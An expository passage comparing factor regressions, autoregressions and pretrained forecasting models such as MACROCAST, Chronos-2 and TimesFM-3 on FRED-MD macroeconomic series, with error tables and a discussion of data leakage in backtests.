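Since 2023, researchers have built neural networks that are trained on very large collections of series and can then forecast a new series without further estimation. *MACROCAST* compares its factor regression with two such general-purpose models, Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small, and with a new model, also called MACROCAST. The table shows the median mean squared error over the 123 series, relative to the autoregression.

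| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor regression | 0.958 | 1.008 | 1.010 | 1.014 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.982 | 1.034 | 1.026 | 1.059 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.004 | 1.006 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| MACROCAST | 0.943 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.990 |

The medians for MACROCAST and the factor regression differ by 0.015 at one month, 0.034 at three and 0.024 at twelve. These differences are small, but MACROCAST was more consistent, beating the autoregression for about 86 percent of the series at one month and 75 percent at twelve. Carriero and colleagues judge significance with the Diebold–Mariano test, though they accept that it tends to be too cautious for nested models. By that test, MACROCAST's improvement was significant at the 10 percent level for more than half the series at one month,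 but not at longer horizons.

For some targets the gap was much larger. At one month, MACROCAST's squared error relative to the autoregression was 0.56 for employment and 0.74 for the funds rate, while the factor regression's was 0.76 and 2.48. The factor regression was better at one month for industrial production (0.94 against 0.97) and unemployment (0.88 against 0.92). Chronos-2 did best on housing, where its typical relative error fell from 0.78 at one month to 0.58 at twelve. An autoregression with one lag describes the slow cycles in housing poorly, so a benchmark with more lags would probably shrink that advantage.

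MACROCAST's gains in forecasting employment, unemployment and the funds rate came mostly around the 2001 recession and the 2008–09 crisis. The autoregression was hard to beat in calm expansions, and it forecast the funds rate much better than MACROCAST during the steady increases of 2022–23.

General-purpose models may have an unfair advantage in such tests. The training data of a model released in 2025 may include the actual US employment figures for 2008, in which case its "forecast" for 2008 partly reproduces those figures. Even without the exact figures, training on revised data gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

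Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to rule out both problems. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series. Then, for each month's version of FRED-MD, they trained it further on 2,100 artificial panels built only from the data available by then. Of these, 300 came from an estimated factor model, 900 from autoregressions and vector autoregressions, and 900 from randomly rearranged blocks of the real data. MACROCAST's training therefore includes the co-movement that a factor regression uses. However, Carriero and colleagues designed the model in 2026, after the whole test period, so they already knew the history.

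Waiting for new data also avoids leakage. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tests models on 101 FRED-MD series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 240 months. The documented training data for Google's TimesFM-3 end before this period. AutoARIMA, which selects a traditional univariate model for each series, was the most accurate. A few series worsened TimesFM-3's average because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

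Two of the other pretrained models came out during those 18 months, so the study also compares forecasts for November 2025 onward alone. AutoARIMA again came first, with an average absolute error of 0.72 after adjusting for how variable each series is. TimesFM-3 scored 0.86 and beat only the naive benchmarks. However, all the forecasts start from the same month, so a single unusual year could have decided the ranking. They also use raw levels, which mostly trend, whereas *MACROCAST* tests forecasts of transformed series such as growth rates, so both studies can be right about the data they tested.
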